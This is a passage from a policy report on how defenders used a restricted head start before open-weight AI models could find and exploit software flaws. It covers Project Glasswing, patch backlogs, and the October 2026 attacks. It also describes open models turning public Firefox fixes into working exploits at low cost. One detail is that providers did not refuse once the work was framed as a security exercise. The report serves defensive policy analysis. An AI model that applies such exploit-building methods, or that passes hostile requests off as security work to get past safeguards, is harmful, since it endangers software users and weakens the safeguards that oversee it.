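A staged release by one developer does little to postpone A when other developers are a few months behind. It can still be valuable because it lets testers and defenders start work before A, while most attackers are waiting for access.

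### Why preparation makes delay more valuable

Restriction and adaptation are not always complements in the economist's sense that having more of one makes the other more valuable. In the four-year example, attacks came at a steady rate, so the restriction prevented harm whether or not anyone had prepared, and it became less valuable once a defence was working.

The relationship changes when most of the harm comes in a first wave. Suppose 10,000 organisations run software with old flaws, and each will lose $100,000 soon after criminals get an AI system that can find them. The wave will cost $1 billion, whenever it comes. If defenders fix a share r of the organisations each month, a buffer of B months saves

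$1 billion × r × B,

up to the point where every organisation is safe.

| Share fixed each month | Saved in 5 months | Saved in 8 months | Value of the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4% | $200 million | $320 million | $120 million |
| 8% | $400 million | $640 million | $240 million |

The benefit of a delay here is its length multiplied by the speed of preparation, so delay and preparation are strict complements. With no preparation, three more months only postpone the same loss. If defenders work twice as fast, the same three months are worth twice as much. Real threats usually combine a first wave with steady attacks afterwards, so delay alone has some value, but much less than it would with preparation.

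A restriction can delay a capability and still leave society less prepared for it, if it also slows the preparation. Suppose a restriction lengthens the buffer from five months to eight by keeping a model from everyone, including defenders. Suppose also that the share of organisations fixed each month falls from 4% to 2% because defenders have worse tools. Then only 16% of the organisations are safe when the buffer ends, compared with 20% under the shorter restriction.

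### Giving defenders access first

Developers can avoid that problem by giving vetted defenders the model before the public gets it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The defenders can then search their own systems for the flaws that attackers will later be able to find.

OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, dates from 12 May 2026, according to Turner's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026). At first, each organisation needed its own approval to use the models. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would also build the models into products and services that their customers already use. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted more than 35 such products and services, and thousands of individual users across 2,000 approved organisations and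 workspaces. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure access rather than repairs.

Approving security suppliers is quicker than vetting every customer, because one approval can protect thousands of organisations. But this reaches only organisations that pay for security services, and the least protected ones often don't.

Defenders' tools can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities, and says it is uncertain whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. It cites one study that found that biology already favours the attacker and that AI may make this worse. Early access is therefore easier to justify for defenders who can act on what they find, such as software companies that can repair their own code.

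### Organisations without security staff

Free tools are of little use to an organisation with nobody to run them. Cleaveland (2026) argues in *Project Kaleidoscope* that dentists, food banks, schools and rural utilities often can't keep up with software updates, let alone train and supervise AI agents. An attack on one supplier can affect many such organisations at once. In May 2026, criminals exploited a flaw in Canvas, a teaching platform, stealing data and disrupting classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions.

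Cleaveland proposes more people, citing a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a cyber resilience programme as those working alone. This is encouraging, but completing a programme doesn't show that a utility can withstand an attack. If the utilities chose whether to have a coach, the more motivated ones may also have been more likely to ask for one.

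Some of the people needed are already available. Volunteers in the civilian cyber corps of Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio help public bodies, and students do similar work in clinics at some universities. Regional centres in Arizona, Texas and Oregon give public agencies and other local organisations free, continuing security support. If ten analysts at such a centre can look after 200 small utilities, each utility needs a twentieth of an analyst, which is much easier to fund than a full-time post. Cleaveland wants governments and others to fund more of these centres, and wants AI companies to give the centres early access to defensive models. An existing centre could pass on a new tool within weeks, whereas setting up a new centre would probably use most of a five-month buffer.

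In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for the same organisations, and it wants recipients to use it within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software have priority. OpenAI acknowledges that access alone isn't enough, and is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. The $1 billion is hard to compare with a cash grant, since much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company less than their listed price. Six months is also very little time for small organisations to spend that much on repairs.

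Small organisations also need to know which products work. Nouri proposes a public-private coalition to set standards and test defensive AI, followed by step-by-step guides and public infrastructure support for small utilities, schools and local governments. He adds that these tools need protection too, because a defensive system inside a power station's controls handles sensitive data and would be a valuable target.

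### Where the cycle of adaptation breaks down

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then implement them and measure the results. No single institution can do all of this. Developers know the most about the models, but water system operators know where their systems are vulnerable, and only a government can change the law.

Risk assessment is poor when nobody collects reports of incidents. Outsiders know how the OALABS attacker used AI because the owner of a hacked server copied his files. The companies he broke into could easily have seen only an ordinary intrusion. Three of the paper's nine recommendations concern better information: governments should fund people to measure and predict AI risks, give outside assessors real influence on high-stakes decisions, and set up incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers.

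The European Union has begun incident reporting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a non-binding code under which they report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. But a developer can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, so victims have to report as well. Casper and Mindermann list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as one of their priorities. Such a scheme would need to accept reports where AI involvement is only suspected, since victims will rarely be sure.

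Choosing a response is difficult when nobody is responsible for the whole problem. A flaw in a utility's control software concerns the software company, the utility, its regulator and the national cyber agency, and each may expect another to deal with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly, which an official responsible only for airports might have counted as a success. But road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still late.

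There is also little evidence for choosing between responses. The same report, published in February 2026, calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. The report recommends trying measures on a small scale and revising them as results come in. A five-month buffer leaves little time for that, so pilots are more useful if they start before the warning.

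Some threats will also come as a surprise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that unknown incidents are difficult to prepare for. This is a reason to spend part of the money on measures that help in most emergencies, such as trained responders and tested backups, even if a specialised defence would work better against the expected attack.

Implementation can fail even when people know what to do. Bernardi and colleagues point to poor shared understanding, a lack of money or skilled staff, and weak international coordination. They recommend teaching the public and decision-makers about AI, criminalising some harmful uses, and having national AI safety institutes cooperate on testing models before release. In 2024 the UK's institute was not getting frontier models before release, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with institutes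 in several countries, but by June 2026 it was testing Fable 5 before launch.

Weak state capacity is harder to fix during a buffer, because a ministry can't recruit and train a team of inspectors in five months. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage may be permanent if the state responds late. Their example is job losses large enough to cause mass discontent and political instability, which would be much harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

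Many useful measures are public goods, meaning that people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Suppose a repair to shared software costs $1 million and saves each of 50 utilities $60,000. Together they would save $3 million, but no single utility will pay $1 million to save $60,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts underinvestment for this reason, and also notes that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Governments can pay for the repair themselves, offer tax credits, or promise to buy a defence once someone develops it. They can also make companies liable for harm, or rely on insurers to charge careless customers more. Liability and insurance may change habits over several years, but they are probably too slow for a buffer that lasts only months.

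Two of the 2024 paper's recommendations address this shortage directly. The first is that governments should give AI companies incentives to develop and share defensive systems. The second is that governments, philanthropists and companies should put enough money into adaptation.

Companies responsible for a risk may leave others to deal with it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have used the word "resilience" when arguing against regulation, and that critics see it as a way to pass responsibility to people downstream. The paper proposes assessing companies that deploy AI agents by how much they help others cope, for instance by providing tools to detect failures or setting limits on use in critical services. The assessment also considers how widely a company's agents are used, because a company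 whose agents run in many hospitals makes society more vulnerable to a fault in them.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

British public funding for this work mostly comes in small grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects on safeguarding infrastructure and other societal systems, each receiving up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a further £5 million programme, with the same limit per project, for preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. UK AISI reports that its fund for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, gave larger grants of up to £1 million in 2025.

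ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a much larger British programme with £59 million in total funding, now includes cyber defence. In a call that closed in July 2026, it offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team that would secure a critical system using AI and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. A separate team would get £2–3 million to attack the results, which should give better evidence than the defenders' own tests. In the United States, DARPA is funding TRACTOR to translate old C code into Rust, which would eliminate a common class of security flaw. If these projects succeed, they could protect systems against attackers using any model, but neither is likely to be finished within one short buffer.

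The largest private sums are harder to interpret, because adding up everything that funders call resilience would overstate what they spend on adaptation. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* refers to spending on all the foundation's programmes, one of which is an AI resilience programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. OpenAI says this programme will cover the effects of AI on children and young people, preparation for biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Most of the work on biological threats would count as adaptation here, but making models safer by default is closer to restriction. According to Fortune (2026), the foundation also announced $40.5 million in grants to community organisations in December, for purposes including AI literacy and economic opportunity.

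The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares resilience funding with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. This comparison shows where the money goes, but not how much adaptation needs. An official would learn more by estimating the cost of one measure, such as coaching every small water utility in her state, and comparing it with the budget.

### Signs that adaptation has happened

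Funding figures and launch dates show only that somebody intends to adapt. To find out whether anything has changed, officials should look at the organisations the measure is meant to protect, and preferably test them.

| Announcement | Evidence of change | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Free AI security tools for utilities | Share that have used them to fix a serious flaw | Share that withstand a test attack by outsiders |
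| Guidance on software updates | Share of systems updated within two weeks | The same share among the smallest organisations |
| An incident reporting scheme | Days from a report to a warning for others | Share of staged incidents that staff report |
| Recovery plans for hospitals | Share that have restored records from offline backups | Hours needed in an unannounced drill |

Some of these resemble indicators in the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, such as how quickly people install updates and how well a country tracks cyber incidents. Its trial on Australia showed that such measurements are hard to interpret, because the researchers had no agreed level of resilience to compare Australia with and many of their sources were rankings. A country can rank near the top and still be badly prepared if the others are worse. Up-to-date information was also often hard to find, which is a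 problem because the buffer may be shorter than the time between two surveys.

Convenient proxy measures can mislead. The framework suggests estimating the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people using GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but most programmers don't defend networks. Simons and colleagues tried their company assessment on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers a monitoring tool, but not whether its customers have switched it on. The number of reported incidents may rise because there are more attacks or because a new reporting scheme is working, so the table uses staged incidents, where the true number is known.

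Measurements are most useful when an official compares them with the time left. Suppose 20% of a state's water utilities have divided their networks when a five-month buffer begins, and she wants 80% to have done so by the end. The share has to rise by 12 percentage points a month. If it has reached only 26% after two months, it is rising by three points a month. At that rate it would take another 18 months to reach 80%, and only three months of the buffer are left. She still has time to send in more engineers, start with the utilities that serve the most people, or ask for the restriction to stay in place longer.

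## Software vulnerabilities in 2026: what a head start for defenders achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and build working attacks on them without help. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would repair the flaws before attackers had a similar model. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable skills. This is the most informative case so far of how defenders use the time that a restriction gives them.

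A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something it should prevent, such as showing them another user's files. An exploit is a working attack on such a flaw, and a patch is a code change that fixes it. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can read its code. The people who look after an open-source project are its maintainers. Some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

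### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders access to the model. Anthropic invited about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its secure design, for 27 years. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes another in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker host a convincing fake of a bank's website, and the maintainers have since patched it.

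Other developers were close behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). On 16 June, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights on or about 28 August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model.

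How long the head start lasted depends on whose head start it was.

| Start of the buffer | Time until about 28 August |
|---|---|
| February: Anthropic begins searching open-source code with an early version | 6 to 7 months |
| 7 April: the first Glasswing partners get access | 143 days |
| 12 May: OpenAI opens Daybreak, its similar programme | 108 days |
| 22 May: a maintainer gets a first report from Anthropic | 98 days |

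The February start date comes from Anthropic's description of the project. The last row represents maintainers who had no access to the model and could only wait for someone to tell them about a flaw. For the public, the best figure is 143 days, because the April announcement was the first clear warning that such a model existed. That is about 4.7 months, which fits the open-weight lags that AISI measured. The buffer would be more than two years long if counted from May 2024, when American research agencies were already preparing for AI that finds flaws, but software companies can't use a forecast to identify which lines of code to repair.

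The end date is debatable too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the June model was already good enough to change how criminals work. If he is right, the buffer lasted only 70 days. But attackers still had to learn how to use GLM-5.3 once they had downloaded it, which gave defenders some extra time after August.

### What defenders found and how much they fixed

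In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model caught in Firefox 148.

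CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by either the partners or Anthropic have so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figures come from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

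It is unknown how many of these flaws the partners have repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. There are indirect signs of a lot of repair work. The firewall maker Palo Alto Networks put five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

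Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each finding in open-source software from discovery to repair. The May figures here are from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid after review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
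| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. Between the two dates they received about 21 reports a day and patched about three, so the number of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the reports are wrong and others are duplicates.

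VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and calls that a staggering failure. According to KIberblick, this count covers only findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also divides its count by all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody has yet reported to a maintainer. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which KIberblick thinks explains its sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

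Work first piled up at human review of the model's findings, which Anthropic calls the step that limits the whole process. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the total, and 94.2% of those were valid. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 83%, and it counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decide not to fix as valid.

Maintainers then had a backlog of flaws to patch. An article on longform.social reports that by late May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. Several said they severely lacked capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They also faced a flood of poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

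Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, has described spending hours in May on five flaws that Anthropic had presented as confirmed. Only one held up, and it was of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had analysed or published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and it may have fewer serious flaws left to find because it is carefully maintained. But the severity ratings seem to be inflated more generally. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

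Results from KIberblick, a smaller project that runs its own AI-assisted search, suggest that checking findings before reporting them leads to more repairs. KIberblick reports that it has sent 120 findings to 15 projects, each with reproducible evidence, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison favors KIberblick because it could choose what to scan and never overwhelmed maintainers with reports. Still, if a maintainer can handle only ten reports a month, sending ten good ones will improve security more than sending a hundred that are mostly noise.

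The last delay comes after the maintainers have fixed the vulnerability. Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" doesn't mean users have installed the patch. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, which distributes open-source software, told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability.

Anthropic usually gave maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw. If a maintainer used all 90 and a large company then took 40 to install the patch, the total would be 130 days, 13 fewer than the buffer. Only flaws that Anthropic reported by 20 April, when it had barely started, would have been patched by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the maintainer took 30 days instead, reports sent as late as 19 June would have been in time. Finding flaws faster would have helped very little in either case.

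More people and money have since gone into repairs. In late May, Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell, which they describe as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find vulnerabilities and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, a smaller security company, committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and is willing to take over maintenance when nobody else will. Lightwell was announced during the buffer, but a project of that size needs time to get going, so most of its benefit will probably come after the buffer ends.

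In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole account. He found it odd that defenders had patched almost none of the dangerous flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details that would let others check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he was right, attackers may have had comparable tools in April, which would make the head start shorter than the dates suggest. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview was better, at least at long attacks, since no earlier model had completed AISI's simulations.

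### How far the capability had spread by autumn

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the US government's testers judged the model to be about four months behind leading American systems.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2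 and Opus 4.6 never did. That rate is low, but an attacker who can try many targets needs only a few successes.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was even cheaper. Starting from public information about two known flaws, it produced a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40. It needed only 20 minutes of the researchers' attention.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, so independent results are valuable. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested whether an attacker with modest resources could use GLM-5.3 against the latest version of Firefox. The test exploited the patch gap, the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users receive it. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so outsiders can see a fix in its code before the version that contains it is ready.

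The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public at each version's release and up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it produced a webpage that could read a file from any visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies that ran the model for them, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like an attacker's.

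The $1,000 excludes most of the spending. Including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, the attack on Firefox cost over $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each version compromised. An amateur would struggle to pay for that research, but a criminal group could pay for it once and reuse it every week. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

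GLM-5.3's memory of open-source code, which helped it in Irregular's tests, can't fully explain the Firefox result. The fixes appeared after GLM-5.3 was finished, so it had to infer what they repaired, even if it had memorized much of the browser's other code.

Firefox's defenders had made unusually good use of the head start, but the browser was still compromised six times. To see how this can happen, suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders fix 90 of them. If an attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix 99, that chance drops to 10%. Most of the safety comes from the last few repairs, but programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code. Defenders had a harder task in the Epoch experiment than in this example because the fixes themselves pointed to flaws.

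By then the leading closed models had moved further ahead. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that in another project, an unreleased Claude model found flaws in Chrome, to which Google assigned 62 tracking numbers and which it has patched. Defenders with access to such models still have an advantage over someone using GLM-5.3, but it helps only with flaws for which they can write and distribute fixes in time.

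### The attacks of October

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and some people began to talk about a "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. They could let an outsider run commands on a server. PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October.

One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. After the announcement, it saw widespread attempts. Hacktron, a security company, reviewed the outcome at the end of the month and found that confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. The largest documented campaign took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, along with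 an internal management server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Wiz, a company that monitors customers' cloud systems, had not seen any attack succeed from start to finish in its own data.

The confirmed figure is a minimum, because some victims won't have noticed a break-in and others won't have reported it. Still, relatively few attacks are likely to have succeeded. An exploit that works on one PHP server rarely works on the next, so attackers have to adapt it to each target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models did this within hours, while the open models failed. If open models improve at this step, a similar flaw could do much more damage.

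AI's contribution to the actual attacks is unclear. The researchers who discovered the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google found an exposed server in November with a program that attackers had built to research vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks.

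Defenders responded unevenly to the October flaws. In the first week, the number of vulnerable machines that Wiz could see on the internet fell by about 67%, but nearly half of the organisations that had been vulnerable still had at least one exposed machine. Many people run PHP without knowing it, because it comes inside another product, as it did in the firewalls. On 28 October, the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

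The other problems that week show that protecting users depends heavily on who has to act. When someone reported compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, Google's Chrome team blocked them within two hours. Users didn't have to do anything, and nobody has confirmed any misuse. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had patched its flaws in early August, but many owners never installed the update. Attackers began taking over their machines on 17 October, a day after a researcher published the details. Automatic updates would probably have helped those owners, but a faster AI scanner would not have, because a patch already existed.

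Even skilled people can make mistakes when installing a patch. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, an operating system, use GitLab, a program for managing code. In October they tried to patch a flaw in GitLab but mistakenly installed the version just before the one with the fix. After attackers targeted them, they upgraded again, but the way they installed the new version left the flaw open. They found no evidence of a successful break-in but couldn't rule one out, so they rebuilt the system and changed every password.

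### When a patch tells attackers where to look

A patch shows what was wrong with the old code, so anyone who studies it can learn how to attack people who haven't installed it. This applies to every flaw that Glasswing's partners repair in public. Before AI, working backwards from a patch took an expert a good deal of time. Ament and colleagues found that an open-weight model can do it in under two days.

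A user is exposed for roughly the time a patch takes to reach them minus the time an attacker needs to build an exploit from that patch. The table uses an assumed 30 days for the time an expert would have needed to build the exploit without AI.

| Time until the user has the patch | Exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 5 days |
| 40 days | 10 days | 38 days |

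Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which would have been often enough under the old conditions. The large companies in Hellekson's estimate would be exposed for more than a month after almost every critical patch. Hellekson adds that, by some measures, attackers now start exploiting flaws about a week before defenders know they exist, which would mean the exposure begins before the patch is released.

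It doesn't follow that defenders should leave flaws alone. Let q be the chance that attackers would find a hidden flaw by themselves within a year, and s the share of users who still lack the patch when an exploit is ready. If defenders keep quiet, they put everyone at risk with probability q. If they publish a patch, they put a share s at risk almost for certain. Over that year, publishing exposes fewer people on average when

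q > s.

If attackers have a 30% chance of finding a flaw on their own and 20% of users are slow to update, publishing the flaw is better than keeping it secret. If the attackers' chance were 10%, keeping it secret would look better for the first year, but the flaw would still be there in the second and third. AI raises both the chance that attackers find the flaw and the share of users who update too late, because it helps attackers find hidden flaws and gives users less time to update.

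Some evidence suggests that q has gone up. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to about 1,670. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that when a finding waits too long, somebody else discovers it first. Some duplicates may only be repeated reports from Anthropic's own scans, but Anthropic seems to agree about the trend. It no longer considers independent rediscovery unlikely, so in November it cut the time it gives vendors and maintainers to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. They will have 45 days to fix other flaws. Google's Project Zero, which also looks for flaws, will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

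A shorter deadline is hard on maintainers who were already overloaded. Anthropic promises to send a patch or a temporary protection with each report where it can, and to agree on longer timetables for software that is difficult to update, such as the systems that run infrastructure. It has also given maintainers an extra 30 days on serious flaws whose old deadline had passed. But a deadline doesn't give unpaid volunteers any more time to write patches, and publishing a flaw at 30 days without a patch would save attackers the work of finding it.

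Reducing s looks more promising. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security repairs private until they are ready to release them, and move them from test versions to the public faster. Keeping repairs private conflicts with the habit of developing open-source software in public. It also won't work for long by itself, because AI is getting better at identifying repairs in finished programs, even when the source code is secret. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can.

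### Whether the world could have coped without the head start

Before October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that little would have gone badly wrong if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of the harm people had predicted. He thought there would clearly have been more attacks with an open-weight Mythos, but that "the world would have been more or less fine". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October attacks, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead for anyone who wasn't expecting a period of turbulence.

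He was answering strong warnings. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread to people who wouldn't use them safely, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, predicted chaos, which Lambert considers a more reasonable description. According to IT Brew, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that attackers would "gain disproportionate benefit" because companies had designed their patching for a slower world.

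Lambert's best point is that a flaw is only one step towards harm. Someone who can attack Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious page and then profit from the data it collects. The PHP flaws fit this, since a great many attempts led to few confirmed break-ins. He also reads the reports of exhausted emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. That is fair as long as the teams can keep up, but the same people can't handle that much work every week.

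Saxe's argument is a problem for Lambert because it doesn't depend on new flaws. Saxe says most criminal hackers aren't held up by any single task. An AI agent running on their own machines could help with the whole job, from breaking in to moving through a victim's network, while they supervise several attacks at once. This harm would appear as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which two months of looking for a catastrophe wouldn't detect.

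The same skills are useful to defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge in their criticism of GLM-5.3. A security team that could not get into Glasswing can now search its own code with an open model. Whether this makes up for the help to attackers depends mostly on who can act on a discovery sooner. A browser company can fix a flaw and send the patch to all its users within days, while the owner of an old firewall has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update and then notice it. The balance between offence and defence probably differs more between these two cases than between one AI model and the next.

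Neither Lambert's main evidence nor any later data can show how dangerous such a model would have been without a head start for defenders. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for 143 days. By then, Firefox alone had 271 fewer vulnerabilities, and partners had found well over 100,000 in other software. A leak in April would have come before any of this work. The modest damage in autumn is therefore equally compatible with Lambert's view that such a model was never very dangerous and with Anthropic's view that the head start made it less so.

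VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that most of the flaws weren't much use to attackers. But dangerous flaws would also go unexploited if defenders repaired them in time.

The effect of the head start also depends on what would have happened without it. The extreme alternative is a leak of the weights, but Anthropic could also have sold access to everyone in April with filters on cyber requests. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.5, which The Decoder notes was already generally available in May and came close to Mythos Preview on most exploit-building tests. Compared with filtered general access, Glasswing's advantage would be that defenders had fewer restrictions and some weeks of exclusive use, probably a much smaller effect than the one people argue about.

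Better evidence on part of this may arrive over the next year. Anthropic's ledger contains digital fingerprints of findings it hasn't yet made public, which outsiders can use to check the details once they are published. If attackers exploit one of these flaws in the meantime, researchers will be able to see whether Anthropic already knew about it and how long it had been waiting for a reviewer to check it, a maintainer to fix it or a user to install the fix. A count of such cases would give a minimum estimate of the harm that faster repairs could have prevented during the same head start.

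## Biological attacks: defences that take years to build

Mozilla can send a repaired version of Firefox to every user within days. Defences against a disease can't be distributed that quickly. Factories have to make each dose of a vaccine, somebody has to inject it, and builders have to improve ventilation one building at a time. Most of this work would take longer than the 143 days that Project Glasswing gave software defenders.

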